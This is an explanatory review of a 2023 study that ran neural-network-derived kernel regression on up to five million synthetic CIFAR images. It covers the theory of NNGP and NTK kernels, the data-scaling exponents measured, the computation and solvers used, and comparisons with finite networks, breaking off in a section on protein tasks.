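# Kernel regression with infinite-width neural networks on millions of examples (Adlam, Lee, Padhy, Nado and Snoek, 2023)

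## What is kernel regression with an infinitely wide network, and why might its error follow a power law?

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran kernel regression, an old statistical method, on as many as five million images, using kernels they derived from infinitely wide neural networks. Other researchers had already found that the error of ordinary neural networks falls as a power law in the size of the training set, over many orders of magnitude. Nobody had comparable measurements for the corresponding kernels, so it was unclear whether the power law comes from the data or from the choice of model.

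### Prediction from similarities

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from these scores and from the labels of the training examples. For D training inputs X with labels y, the prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + δI)^(−1) y.

K is the kernel matrix, the D × D table of kernel values for every pair of training examples. The row k(x, X) holds the similarities between x and each training example, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a non-negative number that controls how closely the prediction must fit the training labels. Read from right to left, the formula turns the labels into one weight per training example, then multiplies each weight by that example's similarity to x and adds up the results.

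Suppose two training images have the labels 1 and −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, so K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and y = (1, −1). With δ = 0, the weights must reproduce both labels exactly, which requires w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = −1. The solution is (2, −2). The weights are larger than the labels because the images are similar and their contributions to each prediction partly cancel. For a new image with similarities 0.7 and 0.3 to the two, the prediction is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, which is close to the first label. Setting δ = 0.5 shrinks the weights to (1, −1) and this prediction to 0.4. The prediction for the first training image also falls, from 1 to 0.5. This looser fit is useful when some labels are wrong, because an exact fit reproduces the errors.

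In kernel regression, the user picks a kernel and solves one system of linear equations, without the long training run of a neural network. The quality of the result depends almost entirely on the kernel. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Adlam and colleagues put the error at around 40% for a simple kernel based on the distance between images and roughly 10% for a good kernel derived from a network.

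### From a wide network to a kernel

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width of a layer is its number of units. Before training, all the weights are random.

Before training, the network's output is a sum of many random terms, one for each unit in the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as the width grows. In the infinite-width limit, the network is therefore a random function called a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero here, so its covariance describes it completely. This covariance, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, measures how strongly the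 outputs at two inputs x and x′ vary together across random draws of the weights.

Radford Neal noticed the connection in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. More than twenty years passed before Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by letting the width of one layer after another go to infinity. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, treated the case in which all the layers widen together. The kernel of a deep network follows from a recursion:

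K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d_in

K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)]

σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of the weights and biases, and d_in is the number of input coordinates. u and v are Gaussian, with the variances and covariance that the previous layer's kernel assigns to x and x′. For example, suppose a network has ReLU units, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, and two inputs have similarity 1 to themselves and 0 to each other. Then u and v are independent standard Gaussians, and ReLU(u) and ReLU(v) each have a mean of about 0.40, so their expected product is about 0.16. Multiplying by σ_w² gives the two inputs a similarity of about 0.32 after one layer, while each input's similarity to itself stays at 1.

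Kernel regression with the NNGP kernel gives the average prediction of a Bayesian network, one in which the random weights serve as the prior and δ as the variance of the noise in the labels. Most people, however, train networks by gradient descent: they change the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. A step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x, by an amount proportional to

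Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p),

where the sum runs over all the weights and biases θ_p. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In a finite network Θ depends on the random starting weights and drifts during training. Jacot and his co-authors proved that both complications disappear in the limit of infinite width. There Θ converges to a definite function, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the starting variances, and it stays constant for the whole of training.

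With a squared-error loss, training then reduces to a linear differential equation whose solution converges, on average over the random starting function, to kernel regression with Θ and δ = 0. The remaining error shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. In the two-image example, the eigenvalues are 1.5 for (1, 1) and 0.5 for (1, −1), so gradient descent would learn a label common to both images three times as fast as a contrast between them. Stopping early leaves more of the error along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, much as a positive δ does. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found a close correspondence between the two in experiments on CIFAR-10.

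Both constructions are called "neural kernels". The recursion for the NTK includes the NNGP kernel as the last layer's contribution and adds a term for learning in the layers below. Even without this term, the NNGP kernel usually predicted better than the NTK in the 2020 experiments of Lee and colleagues once they had tuned δ for each, and it needed about half the memory and computation.

The drawback of this simplicity is that both kernels are fixed before any data are used. The architecture and the starting variances determine every similarity score, and the labels affect predictions only through the weights on the training examples. A finite network can also learn features, which means that training changes its internal representation of the inputs. For example, if the background of a photograph is irrelevant to its class, training can change the inner layers until they represent two pictures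 of the same animal on different backgrounds similarly. With a fixed kernel, the two pictures keep the similarity score they had at the start.

The proof by Jacot and colleagues shows why feature learning disappears in infinitely wide networks. As the layers widen, the change in each hidden unit during training shrinks towards zero, although the many tiny changes together still change the output. The proof that the kernel and the network agree applies only to a particular kind of training. Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that large learning rates, or a penalty on large weights, can break this agreement even in wide networks, and practitioners routinely use both. The main dispute about neural kernels is how much the lack of feature learning worsens performance as the data grow.

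### What an exponent measures

A scaling law for data has the form

L(D) ≈ c · D^(−α_D),

where L is the test loss (the average error on examples outside the training set), D is the number of training examples and c is a constant. Plotted on logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −α_D. The data scaling exponent α_D fixes the price of improvement, since halving the loss takes 2^(1/α_D) times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5 that means four times the data. With 0.1 it means about a thousand times, and Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, put the exponents of language models below even that. Some fits add a constant to the formula for the part of the loss that no model can remove, such as the inherent unpredictability of text. Only the excess above the constant then follows the power law.

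### Why the loss of a kernel might fall this way

For neural kernels, one can derive such a law from the eigenfunctions of the kernel on the data distribution. These are functions φ_i for which averaging k(x, x′)φ_i(x′) over random inputs x′ gives λ_iφ_i(x), the same function multiplied by a number. These numbers are the eigenvalues, and listed in decreasing order they form the kernel spectrum. Large eigenvalues typically belong to broad, smooth patterns and small ones to fine detail. The target, the function that assigns the correct label to each input, is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. The next step is to determine which of these components can be learned from D examples.

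*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula for this from statistical physics, for labels without noise and δ = 0. On average over training sets, the prediction recovers a share Dλ_i/(κ + Dλ_i) of the i-th component. The quantity κ is the same for all components and is set so that these shares add up to D, so D examples recover the equivalent of D whole components. When the eigenvalues fall as a power law, the components with the largest eigenvalues make up most of this total. Regression recovers almost all of each component well before i = D and almost nothing of those well beyond it, with a gradual transition in between. Up to a constant factor, the loss is the part of the target beyond the D-th eigenfunction.

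Suppose now that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+α_K)) and that the squared size of the target's i-th component is, on average, proportional to λ_i. Adding up everything beyond the D-th component gives

Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α_K)) ≈ D^(−α_K)/α_K,

so the loss falls as D^(−α_K), and the data scaling exponent equals α_K. If α_K = 0.5, the sum beyond the ten-thousandth component is about 0.02, and beyond the millionth about 0.002. A hundred times more data leaves a tenth of the loss.

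The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. Bahri and colleagues satisfy it by generating the labels with a "teacher", a random combination of the kernel's features whose coefficients are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The target is then a sample from the Gaussian process that the kernel describes. The classes of real photographs may not have this structure, and the researchers' check on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results. With the real labels, the coefficients were roughly constant for the infinitely wide version of a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling (the "Myrtle" architecture) and for the features of a trained network, but not for the other infinite-width kernels tested. The loss also fell more slowly on real labels than on the teacher's, so the spectrum alone would have predicted too large an exponent.

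A more general account gives the target an exponent of its own. In the standard formulation, which Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) set out in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, the capacity describes how fast the spectrum decays and the source describes how well the target lines up with the leading eigenfunctions. Write the eigenvalues as i^(−b), so that b = 1 + α_K, and let the squared size of the target's i-th component fall as i^(−(1+2br)). Here b is the capacity exponent and r the source exponent. The same sum over the tail now gives a loss of order D^(−2br) for r below 1. For larger r the target is so easy that the small errors left in the first few eigenfunctions dominate, and the loss falls as D^(−2b) however large r becomes. The two cases together give

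α_D = 2b · min(r, 1).

Atanasov and colleagues show that the random teacher corresponds to r = (b − 1)/(2b), which again gives α_D = α_K. With b = 1.5, r is 1/6 and the exponent is 0.5. A target with r = 1/12 has more of its content in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. With the same kernel and inputs, its exponent is 0.25, so halving the loss takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much.

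Label noise can change the exponent of the power law as the dataset grows. Cui and colleagues found that small datasets show the noise-free exponent, s, even when the labels are noisy. Past a certain size, the excess loss decays with the smaller exponent s/(1 + s) if δ is optimal for each dataset, and stops decaying if δ stays at zero. For s = 0.5, the smaller exponent is 1/3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cause the change at roughly 10,000 examples, and weaker noise would delay it, perhaps beyond the size of any existing dataset. A log-log plot of the error that is straight over a few orders of magnitude could therefore still have a different slope at larger sizes.

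### Which quantity is scarce

The loss of a finite network depends on its number of parameters P as well as on D. Bahri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scaling, according to whether the quantity being increased is the one that limits performance. A network with about a thousand parameters and far more training examples is in the variance-limited regime. It is already close to the best loss its size permits, and more data only reduce the random variation that comes from the choice of training set. The gap between its loss and the limiting loss therefore shrinks as 1/D, whatever the images or the architecture. In the resolution-limited regime, the other quantity is effectively infinite, and increasing the scarce one lets the model capture finer structure in the target. The exponent there usually lies between 0 and 1 and varies with the data.

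An infinitely wide network always has enough parameters, so the amount of data is always the limiting factor. The regression formula has one weight for each training example, and the kernel has an unlimited supply of eigenfunctions, so the model's capacity keeps growing with D. Adlam and colleagues therefore place neural kernels in the resolution-limited regime. An exponent measured on these kernels reflects the spectrum and the target, without any effect from limited model size.

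One possible reason the spectrum follows a power law is geometric. Suppose the images lie on a surface of dimension d, the number of independent ways in which they vary. Halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes 2^d times as many examples, which suggests an exponent proportional to 1/d. The spectrum of a smooth kernel leads to the same conclusion. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), and α_K equals t/d when they fall no faster. Bahri and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data of known dimension and measured exponents close to 4/d. The relation was much less clear on standard image collections.

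In a separate derivation, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) trace the power law directly to the inputs. Their paper, *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, studies Gaussian inputs whose jth coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−a). For a > 1, they prove that the eigenvalues of kernels built from polynomials of the inner product fall with the same exponent a. Experiments on finite networks also suggest that the power law comes from the inputs. When Bahri and colleagues merged the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones, the exponent did not visibly change, whereas adding noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 strongly affected how performance scaled.

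But a spectrum depends on both the kernel and the data distribution. In 2020, Lee and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of several neural kernels on the same images. All the spectra had power-law tails, and the eigenvalues of the convolutional kernel with pooling fell fastest. So the data can explain why there is a power law even though the architecture changes its exponent. Separating the two effects requires testing several kernels on the same images over a wide range of D.

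## How were kernels computed and solved for up to five million examples?

Before 2023, two separate obstacles made it impractical to test several neural kernels over a wide range of D. The first was the time needed to fill in the kernel matrix. For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a graphics processor (GPU) needs less than a minute with the standard RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), according to Adlam and colleagues. The Myrtle kernel takes around 300 GPU hours, at least 18,000 times as long, but lowers the error from about 40% to about 10%. The matrix is symmetric and has about 1.8 billion distinct entries, so each Myrtle entry takes roughly 0.6 milliseconds.

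Myrtle kernel entries are slow to compute mainly because of pooling, which averages a layer's outputs over positions in the image. With pooling, the recursion for the kernel has to track the similarity of every pixel in one image to every pixel in the other, at every layer. Two 32×32 images have about a million such pairs. Computing time grows with the square of the number of pixels, so an entry at 224×224, a usual resolution for ImageNet photographs, would take 2,401 times as long as one at 32×32. Without pooling, the recursion only has to compare pixels in matching positions, so the kernel is much faster to compute.

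The second computational challenge is solving the linear system for the weights. A direct solution needs memory proportional to D² and time proportional to D³, where D is the number of examples. Adlam and colleagues put the limit for a standard CPU at not much more than 50,000 examples. Going from 50,000 to five million multiplies the memory by ten thousand and the time by a million.

### Filling in the matrix

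Adlam and colleagues spread the computation of the kernel matrix over many machines, without reducing the computation each entry required. The work is easy to divide because each entry depends on only two images. They split the upper half of the matrix into blocks of 5,000 × 5,000 entries. Each machine computed blocks on several GPUs and wrote them to disk. The machines did not need to communicate or be in the same place.

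With five million examples, the kernel matrix has 1,000 × 1,000 blocks, but only about 500,000 need to be computed because the matrix is symmetric. Each block holds 25 million numbers, or 200 megabytes at 64 bits per number, so these blocks take up about 100 terabytes.

The images came from CIFAR-5m, which despite its name holds about six million synthetic 32×32 pictures. Other researchers had sampled them from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The run with five million examples used the kernel of an eight-layer convolutional network without pooling (CV8). With the Myrtle kernel, the researchers stopped at 1.6 million examples, and a rough extrapolation suggests that compute time was the reason. If the 300 GPU hours for 60,000 images grow with the square of the number of examples, Myrtle takes about 210,000 GPU hours at 1.6 million examples and would take 2.1 million at five million.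 A thousand GPUs running without pause would need nine days for the smaller matrix and almost three months for the larger one. These estimates assume hardware of the same speed throughout.

Earlier solvers for large datasets saved memory by recomputing kernel entries as needed, which works for an RBF kernel. With a neural kernel, computing all the entries once takes more computation than solving the linear system, and a solver that made a hundred passes would repeat that computation a hundred times. Adlam and colleagues therefore computed every entry once and stored it. The solver could then hold the entries in the memory of many machines, which is fastest, or read them in chunks from fast disks.

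### Solving by conjugate gradients

To find the weights w in (K + δI)w = y, the researchers used conjugate gradients, a method that needs the matrix only for multiplying it with vectors. It starts from w = 0, so the residual e, the part of the labels that the weights do not yet reproduce, equals y. The first search direction p is also y. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Compute q = (K + δI)p, the change in the predictions for a move along p.
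2. Set the step length a = (e·e)/(p·q), the best distance to move in this direction.
3. Replace w by w + ap and e by e − aq.
4. Take as the next direction the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction. The multiple is the new value of e·e divided by the old one, which ensures that later steps do not undo the progress of earlier ones.

In the two-image example with δ = 0, p is (1, −1) and q is (0.5, −0.5), so a = 2/1 = 2. The weights become (2, −2), the residual is zero and the calculation ends after one step. One step is enough because y is an eigenvector of K: multiplying y by K halves it, so a step length of 2 brings the residual to zero. The labels (1, 0) are a mix of both eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. No single step length works for both, so the method needs a second step to reach the weights (4/3, −2/3).

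In exact arithmetic, the number of steps never exceeds the number of distinct eigenvalues, which could be as high as five million. But the predictions barely change once the residual is small, so one can usually stop far earlier. This could take far fewer multiplications than a direct solution. Each step takes about D² multiplications, and a direct solution takes as many multiplications as D/6 steps, which is more than 800,000 steps for five million examples.

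The number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on the spread of the eigenvalues. It grows at worst with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the eigenvalues of a matrix for a million examples fall as i^(−1.5), this ratio is a billion and its square root about 32,000, so the power-law spectrum that explains the scaling law also makes the system hard to solve. A positive δ lowers this ratio by adding the same amount to every eigenvalue, but Adlam and colleagues kept δ tiny, at 10^(−6) by default.

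The usual remedy is a preconditioner, an approximation P of the matrix that is easy to invert. Multiplying both sides of the system by P^(−1) leaves the solution unchanged, and if P is a good approximation, the eigenvalues of the new system lie close to 1. Adlam and colleagues found preconditioning critical for convergence. They built P with a partial pivoted Cholesky factorisation, which picks the training example with the largest similarity to itself, uses its column of K to reproduce part of every other entry, subtracts that part and repeats with the remainder. In the two-image example, the first image's column (1, 0.5) accounts for the whole matrix except 0.75 of the second image's similarity to itself. On a large matrix, a limited number of rounds captures most of the effect of the largest eigenvalues with a small fraction of the computation a full factorisation needs.

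Rounding is another difficulty. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, and a 64-bit number has about sixteen. When the eigenvalues span more than seven orders of magnitude, the rounding errors in a 32-bit matrix can exceed the smallest eigenvalues, and the solution then partly reflects those errors. Adlam and colleagues needed high precision and ran the solver on CPUs. They also cite experiments by Lee and colleagues (2020) as evidence that computing the entries in 32 bits worsens the predictions. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2026) report in *Have ASkotch* that preconditioned conjugate gradients often needed 64-bit numbers to perform well on standard kernels too. Even then, its accuracy on some image tasks peaked and fell towards zero as the iterations continued.

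With so many machines, sending vectors back and forth became a bottleneck. One host computer ran the steps above and left the multiplications to workers. A worker that holds complete rows of K needs the whole vector p at every step. The researchers therefore divided the matrix by columns as well, so that each worker needed only part of p, and the host added up the partial results. If 100 workers share a problem with five million examples and the matrix is divided only by rows, the host sends 40 megabytes to each worker per step, or 4 gigabytes in all. With a 10 × 10 grid, it sends 0.4 gigabytes in all and receives another 0.4.

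### Approximations that need fewer entries

Approximate methods avoid much of this work. Adlam and colleagues compared four of them with the full solution, using the Myrtle NTK and 1.6 million examples from CIFAR-5m:

- *Subset of regressors* predicts only from similarities to m reference examples, although it fits their weights to all the labels.
- *Nyström* estimates every entry of K from the two images' similarities to the m reference examples, then applies the usual formula.
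- *Block diagonal* splits the training set into groups and sets the similarity between images in different groups to zero.
- The *Bayesian committee machine* fits a separate regression to each group and combines the predictions as if the groups were independent.

All four approximations improved as m or the group size grew, and their errors were still falling at 50,000, where the researchers stopped because of the limit for a standard CPU. Subset of regressors and Nyström did best, though Nyström gave poor results until the researchers tuned its δ. All four remained clearly worse than the full solution, but using 50,000 reference examples requires only about a sixteenth as many distinct entries as the full matrix. The researchers picked these examples at random, although more careful selection methods exist.

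A fixed m is a more basic problem for measuring a scaling law. A subset-of-regressors model has only m adjustable weights, so once D is large enough, the model's size keeps the loss from falling further and the curve flattens. The measured exponent would then depend on m as well as on the kernel and the data.

### Faster solvers and cheaper entries

Solvers have improved since 2023. ASkotch, which Rathore and colleagues first released in 2024, solves the full system without multiplying by the whole matrix at each step. Each iteration updates a random block of the weights, by default one hundredth of them, using a preconditioner for that block alone. The researchers ran it on 100 million New York taxi rides, using a single GPU with a 24-hour limit. It predicted ride durations better than Falkon, an established solver that uses reference examples. Preconditioned conjugate gradients did not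 complete a single step in that time.

*BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, October 2026) improved the approach that uses reference examples. Its preconditioner uses only the similarities within groups of these examples, so its memory use does not grow with m. In the paper's tests on a particle-physics dataset, Falkon ran out of memory above 100,000 reference examples, whereas BLOKS reached 3.2 million. BLOKS's accuracy kept rising slightly between 200,000 and 3.2 million. The cap of 50,000 may therefore have limited the accuracy of the approximations in the 2023 comparison.

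Neither solver reduces the compute needed for each neural kernel entry. Both teams tested only RBF, Laplacian and Matérn kernels, which are simple functions of the distance between inputs that a GPU can quickly recompute. By the same extrapolation as before, computing the Myrtle kernel's entries for 100 million images would take about 800 million GPU hours, however fast the solver. Vitale and colleagues report 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-5m, but their inputs were features from MobileNetV2, an ordinary trained network, rather than pixels. MobileNetV2 had already learned those features before the kernel regression began, so the result is not evidence about neural kernels.

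Adlam and colleagues named the computation needed for the kernel entries as a remaining limit and thought that scaling further would probably require approximating the entries, for example by sketching. A sketch turns each image into a list of a few thousand numbers, and the inner product of two lists approximates the kernel value of the two images. The method works with polynomials in x·x′, which can be written as inner products of longer vectors. For example, (x·x′)² is the inner product of the lists of all pairwise products of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this list has 9.4 million numbers, but a random projection can shorten it while roughly preserving inner products. Zandieh, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features*, replaced the functions in the NTK recursion with polynomials and shortened the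 lists at every layer. Their computation runs once per image instead of once per pair, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

Sketching is much faster than computing the exact kernel, but its effect on accuracy varies. For a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sketch of Zandieh and colleagues was at least 150 times faster than the exact kernel and slightly more accurate, at 72.06% against 70.47%. In *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022), Han, Zandieh and colleagues extended the method to other nonlinearities and tried it on a stronger kernel, from a five-layer Myrtle network. The exact kernel took about 151 GPU hours and reached 86–87%. The sketch took 1.4 hours and reached 78.13%, about as good as an exact kernel matrix for 20,000 images, which took 16.8 hours. If the time per image stayed the same, sketching five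 million images would take about 120 GPU hours. The exact kernel would take roughly a million.

A sketch of fixed length has the same drawback as a fixed number of reference examples, since the regression has only as many weights as the sketch has numbers. Han and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, the length sufficient for a good approximation grows with the sum of μ_i/(μ_i + δ) over the eigenvalues μ_i of the kernel matrix. When δ is much smaller than the eigenvalues, almost every term is close to 1 and the sum approaches D. The sketch must then grow with the dataset, which reduces the saving.

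## How much did the kernels gain from more data?

Adlam and colleagues had complete kernel matrices, so they could measure how each kernel's error changed as the training set grew by more than five orders of magnitude. They trained three kernels, CV8, Myrtle and FC3, on subsets of CIFAR-5m, starting from about ten images. FC3 comes from a fully connected network with three hidden layers. All three kernels use ReLU and the same starting variances.

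The researchers tested every kernel on three sets of images: CIFAR-5m images held back from training, the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of 2,000 photographs with the same ten classes.

### Why synthetic images, and at what cost

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so a curve measured on it would end at a hundredth as many examples. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) had built a larger substitute for a different purpose in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They sampled the images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. The samples had no labels, so a second network, 98.5% accurate, assigned each one to a class. Five million of the images are for training and the rest are for testing.

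The samples are independent draws from one distribution, as the theory of the power law assumes. A network assigned the labels, so they are a fixed function of the image and lack the random noise that could change the slope at large D. In real datasets, the samples may not be independent or come from one distribution, and the labels may be noisy.

However, the exponents were measured on synthetic pictures, which one network generated and another labelled. Nakkiran and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to measure how much these pictures differ from real photographs. After training on 50,000 real photographs, it misclassified 5.0% of the real photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set and 9.6% of the synthetic CIFAR-5m test images. After training on 50,000 synthetic pictures, it misclassified 11.0% of the real photographs, more than twice as many as before, and 10.6% of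 the synthetic images.

### The exponents

Adlam and colleagues estimated the data scaling exponent α_D from the mean squared error, which compares the model's ten outputs, one per class, with the correct label.

| Kernel | Largest training set | α_D on CIFAR-5m | α_D on CIFAR-10 | α_D on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC3 | 2 million | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CV8 | 5 million | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
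| Myrtle | 1.6 million | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

On all three test sets, the exponent is larger for more complex kernels. It is smaller when the test images are less like the training images. All the curves are flatter between 10 and 100 examples. Beyond 100 examples, they are nearly straight on logarithmic axes for four to five orders of magnitude.

At an exponent of 0.13, ten times as much data cuts the squared error by 26%, and halving the error takes about 200 times as much data. At 0.09, halving it takes about 2,200 times as much. Over the full range of 100 to 1.6 million images, the squared error falls to about 28% of its initial value at an exponent of 0.13.

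For a kernel, the computation grows even faster than the dataset, because the number of matrix entries grows with the square of D. Halving Myrtle's squared error would take about 40,000 times as many entries. Adlam and colleagues write that the kernels "scale remarkably well" and expect significant improvements from more data. The curves show no sign of levelling off, but by the earlier extrapolation, reducing Myrtle's squared error by another 26% would take around 21 million GPU hours.

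All three kernels follow a power law on the same pictures and labels, but Myrtle's exponent is almost 50% larger than FC3's, so the data alone cannot determine the exponent. The order of the kernels also fits the spectral account, in which the exponent depends on the kernel's eigenvalues as well as on the target.

Architecture may not be the only cause of the differences, however. The researchers whitened the images for the convolutional kernels, applying a linear transformation to reduce the correlations between pixels, and used a different whitening strength for CV8 than for Myrtle. Whitening strongly affects the accuracy of such kernels. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* that it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a five-layer Myrtle kernel from 77.7% to 85.8%, while the corresponding finite network gained only two percentage points.

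The exponents have no error bars, and rounding alone means that FC3's 0.09 and CV8's 0.10 could differ by almost nothing or by nearly 0.02. Myrtle's lead on CIFAR-5m is too large for rounding to explain.

I would be more careful still with the exponents on real photographs.

More synthetic data cannot remove errors that come from the difference between the generator's pictures and photographs. These errors add a constant to the loss, which flattens the fitted line. If the loss on CIFAR-5m fell with an exponent of 0.13 between 100 and 1.6 million images, adding a constant equal to a tenth of the starting loss would lower the fitted exponent to about 0.11. Part of the drop in the exponent from one test set to the next could therefore come from this mismatch instead of slower learning.

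The mismatch affects the simplest kernel, FC3, most. With its largest training set, FC3 classified 78.6% of the CIFAR-5m test images correctly but only 69.9% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Myrtle, also with its largest training set, classified 89.5% and 89.1% correctly.

### Larger photographs

Adlam and colleagues tested a kernel on more detailed real photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes at 64×64 pixels. They used a tuned version of Myrtle, with a normalised exponential function in place of ReLU and extra normalisation layers. They chose these settings by comparing many variants on 1,280 CIFAR-10 training images.

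The kernel's best accuracy was 44.7%, comparable to the 43.1% the researchers cite for a ResNet-18 and the 45.39% they cite for a ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design. Both networks were trained without data augmentation, which such networks normally use.

α_D was 0.06 at full resolution and 0.04 after the researchers shrank the images to 32×32. The photographs and labels were the same, so the detail in the inputs also affects the exponent. The extra detail is expensive, since four times as many pixels mean sixteen times as much computation per kernel entry.

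Full ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, fewer than the largest CIFAR-5m runs used, but it still required too much computation. At the usual ImageNet resolution, each entry of the kernel matrix would take 2,401 times as much computation as it does for CIFAR images, and the whole matrix would need nearly 300 million GPU hours by the same extrapolation. The 1,000 classes would also require solving for 100 times as many sets of weights as the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

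### Altered copies of real photographs

Data augmentation also enlarges a training set, by adding altered copies of the existing images. Adlam and colleagues expanded the CIFAR-10 training set up to 20 times, to one million images. The first doubling added mirror images. For larger sets, they applied one randomly chosen operation to each copy, such as a change of contrast or brightness, followed by a random crop and a random flip.

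With the 20-fold expansion, the tuned Myrtle kernel reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then the record for a pure kernel method. Shankar and colleagues had set the previous record of 89.8%, having added only mirror images to the data. Lee and colleagues noted that the earlier result used settings chosen on the test set, which tends to inflate a score.

Accuracy kept improving as augmentation added altered copies of the real photographs. For FC3 and tuned Myrtle, though, the slope of the error curve changed noticeably where the copies began, which suggests that an altered copy is not equivalent to a new photograph.

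Putting all the augmented copies into one matrix seems to help. In 2020, Lee and colleagues averaged 50 regressions, each on its own augmented batch, and reached 73.2% with the architecture of CV8. A single regression on one million augmented images reached 81.3%. Some of the gain may come from the wider range of alterations, since the earlier work used only crops and flips.

### Kernels against finite networks

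The following accuracies are all on the CIFAR-10 test set, but the training data differ.

| Architecture | Kernel, CIFAR-10 expanded 20 times | Kernel, CIFAR-5m | Finite network, augmented CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC3 | 64.1% | 69.9% (2 million images) | 69.4% |
| CV8 | 81.3% | 83.4% (5 million images) | 85.6% |
| Myrtle | 91.2% (tuned version) | 89.1% (1.6 million images) | 96.0% |

Lee and colleagues trained the first two networks on 45,000 photographs with random crops and flips. Shankar and colleagues trained the Myrtle network with crops, flips and cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Adlam and colleagues did not use cutout for the kernel.

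When the kernel and the finite network both train on augmented photographs, the network is more accurate for all three architectures. Only the FC3 kernel on CIFAR-5m outperforms its network, by half a percentage point, and it uses more than 40 times as many distinct images.

For the two simpler architectures, the training method explains part of the gap. When trained with a small learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the networks of Lee and colleagues reached 65.3% and 83.9%, only 1.2 and 2.6 points above the kernels. A wide network should behave more like its kernel under these conditions. Larger learning rates and a weight penalty accounted for the rest of the gap.

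The Myrtle network was more accurate than the kernel even without augmentation. Shankar and colleagues measured 91.2% for the network and 88.2% for their best kernel on the original photographs, and 93.4% and 89.8% with mirror images added. Augmentation also takes much less computation for a network, which can train on a new version of each image in every pass through the data. A kernel needs another row and column in its matrix for each version. Shankar and colleagues calculated that 100 versions per image would make the matrix 10,000 times larger and could make the system a million times slower to solve.

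Adlam and colleagues compare the Myrtle kernel with a ResNet-18 that was about as accurate but was trained on far fewer pictures. The kernel, trained on 1.6 million synthetic pictures, scored 89.5% on CIFAR-5m and 89.1% on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 scored 89.4% and 89.0%, but Nakkiran and colleagues had trained it on 50,000 synthetic pictures, 32 times fewer, with standard augmentation. If the kernel's squared error follows the fitted power law, it would be about 57% higher with 50,000 pictures. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, scored 90.3% on CIFAR-5m and 91.2% on CIFAR-10 after training on 50,000 synthetic pictures with cutout.

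The factor of 32 somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because augmentation gave it many versions of each picture. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks trained for 100 passes over 50,000 pictures performed nearly as well as networks that saw five million different pictures once. A ResNet-18 might therefore gain little from 1.6 million pictures unless it also trained for longer. The tie does not show that the kernel and the network learn equally well from the same data.

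### Proteins and molecules

Adlam and colleagues also tried neural kernels on data for which good similarity measures are harder to design. One task was to predict the fitness of variants of a shell protein of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which researchers modify to deliver genes into cells. The kernel came from a convolutional network that takes the protein's sequence as input. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted ranking matches the true one and equals 1 for a perfect match.

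The benchmark divides the variants into training and test sets in several ways. In the 1-vs-rest split, for example, models are trained on variants with a single mutation and tested on ranking those with more. Adlam and colleagues compared their kernel with the best results in the benchmark's original 2021 paper. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) provides later scores for comparison, averaged over ten random starts, from a convolutional network trained to put pairs of variants in the right order.

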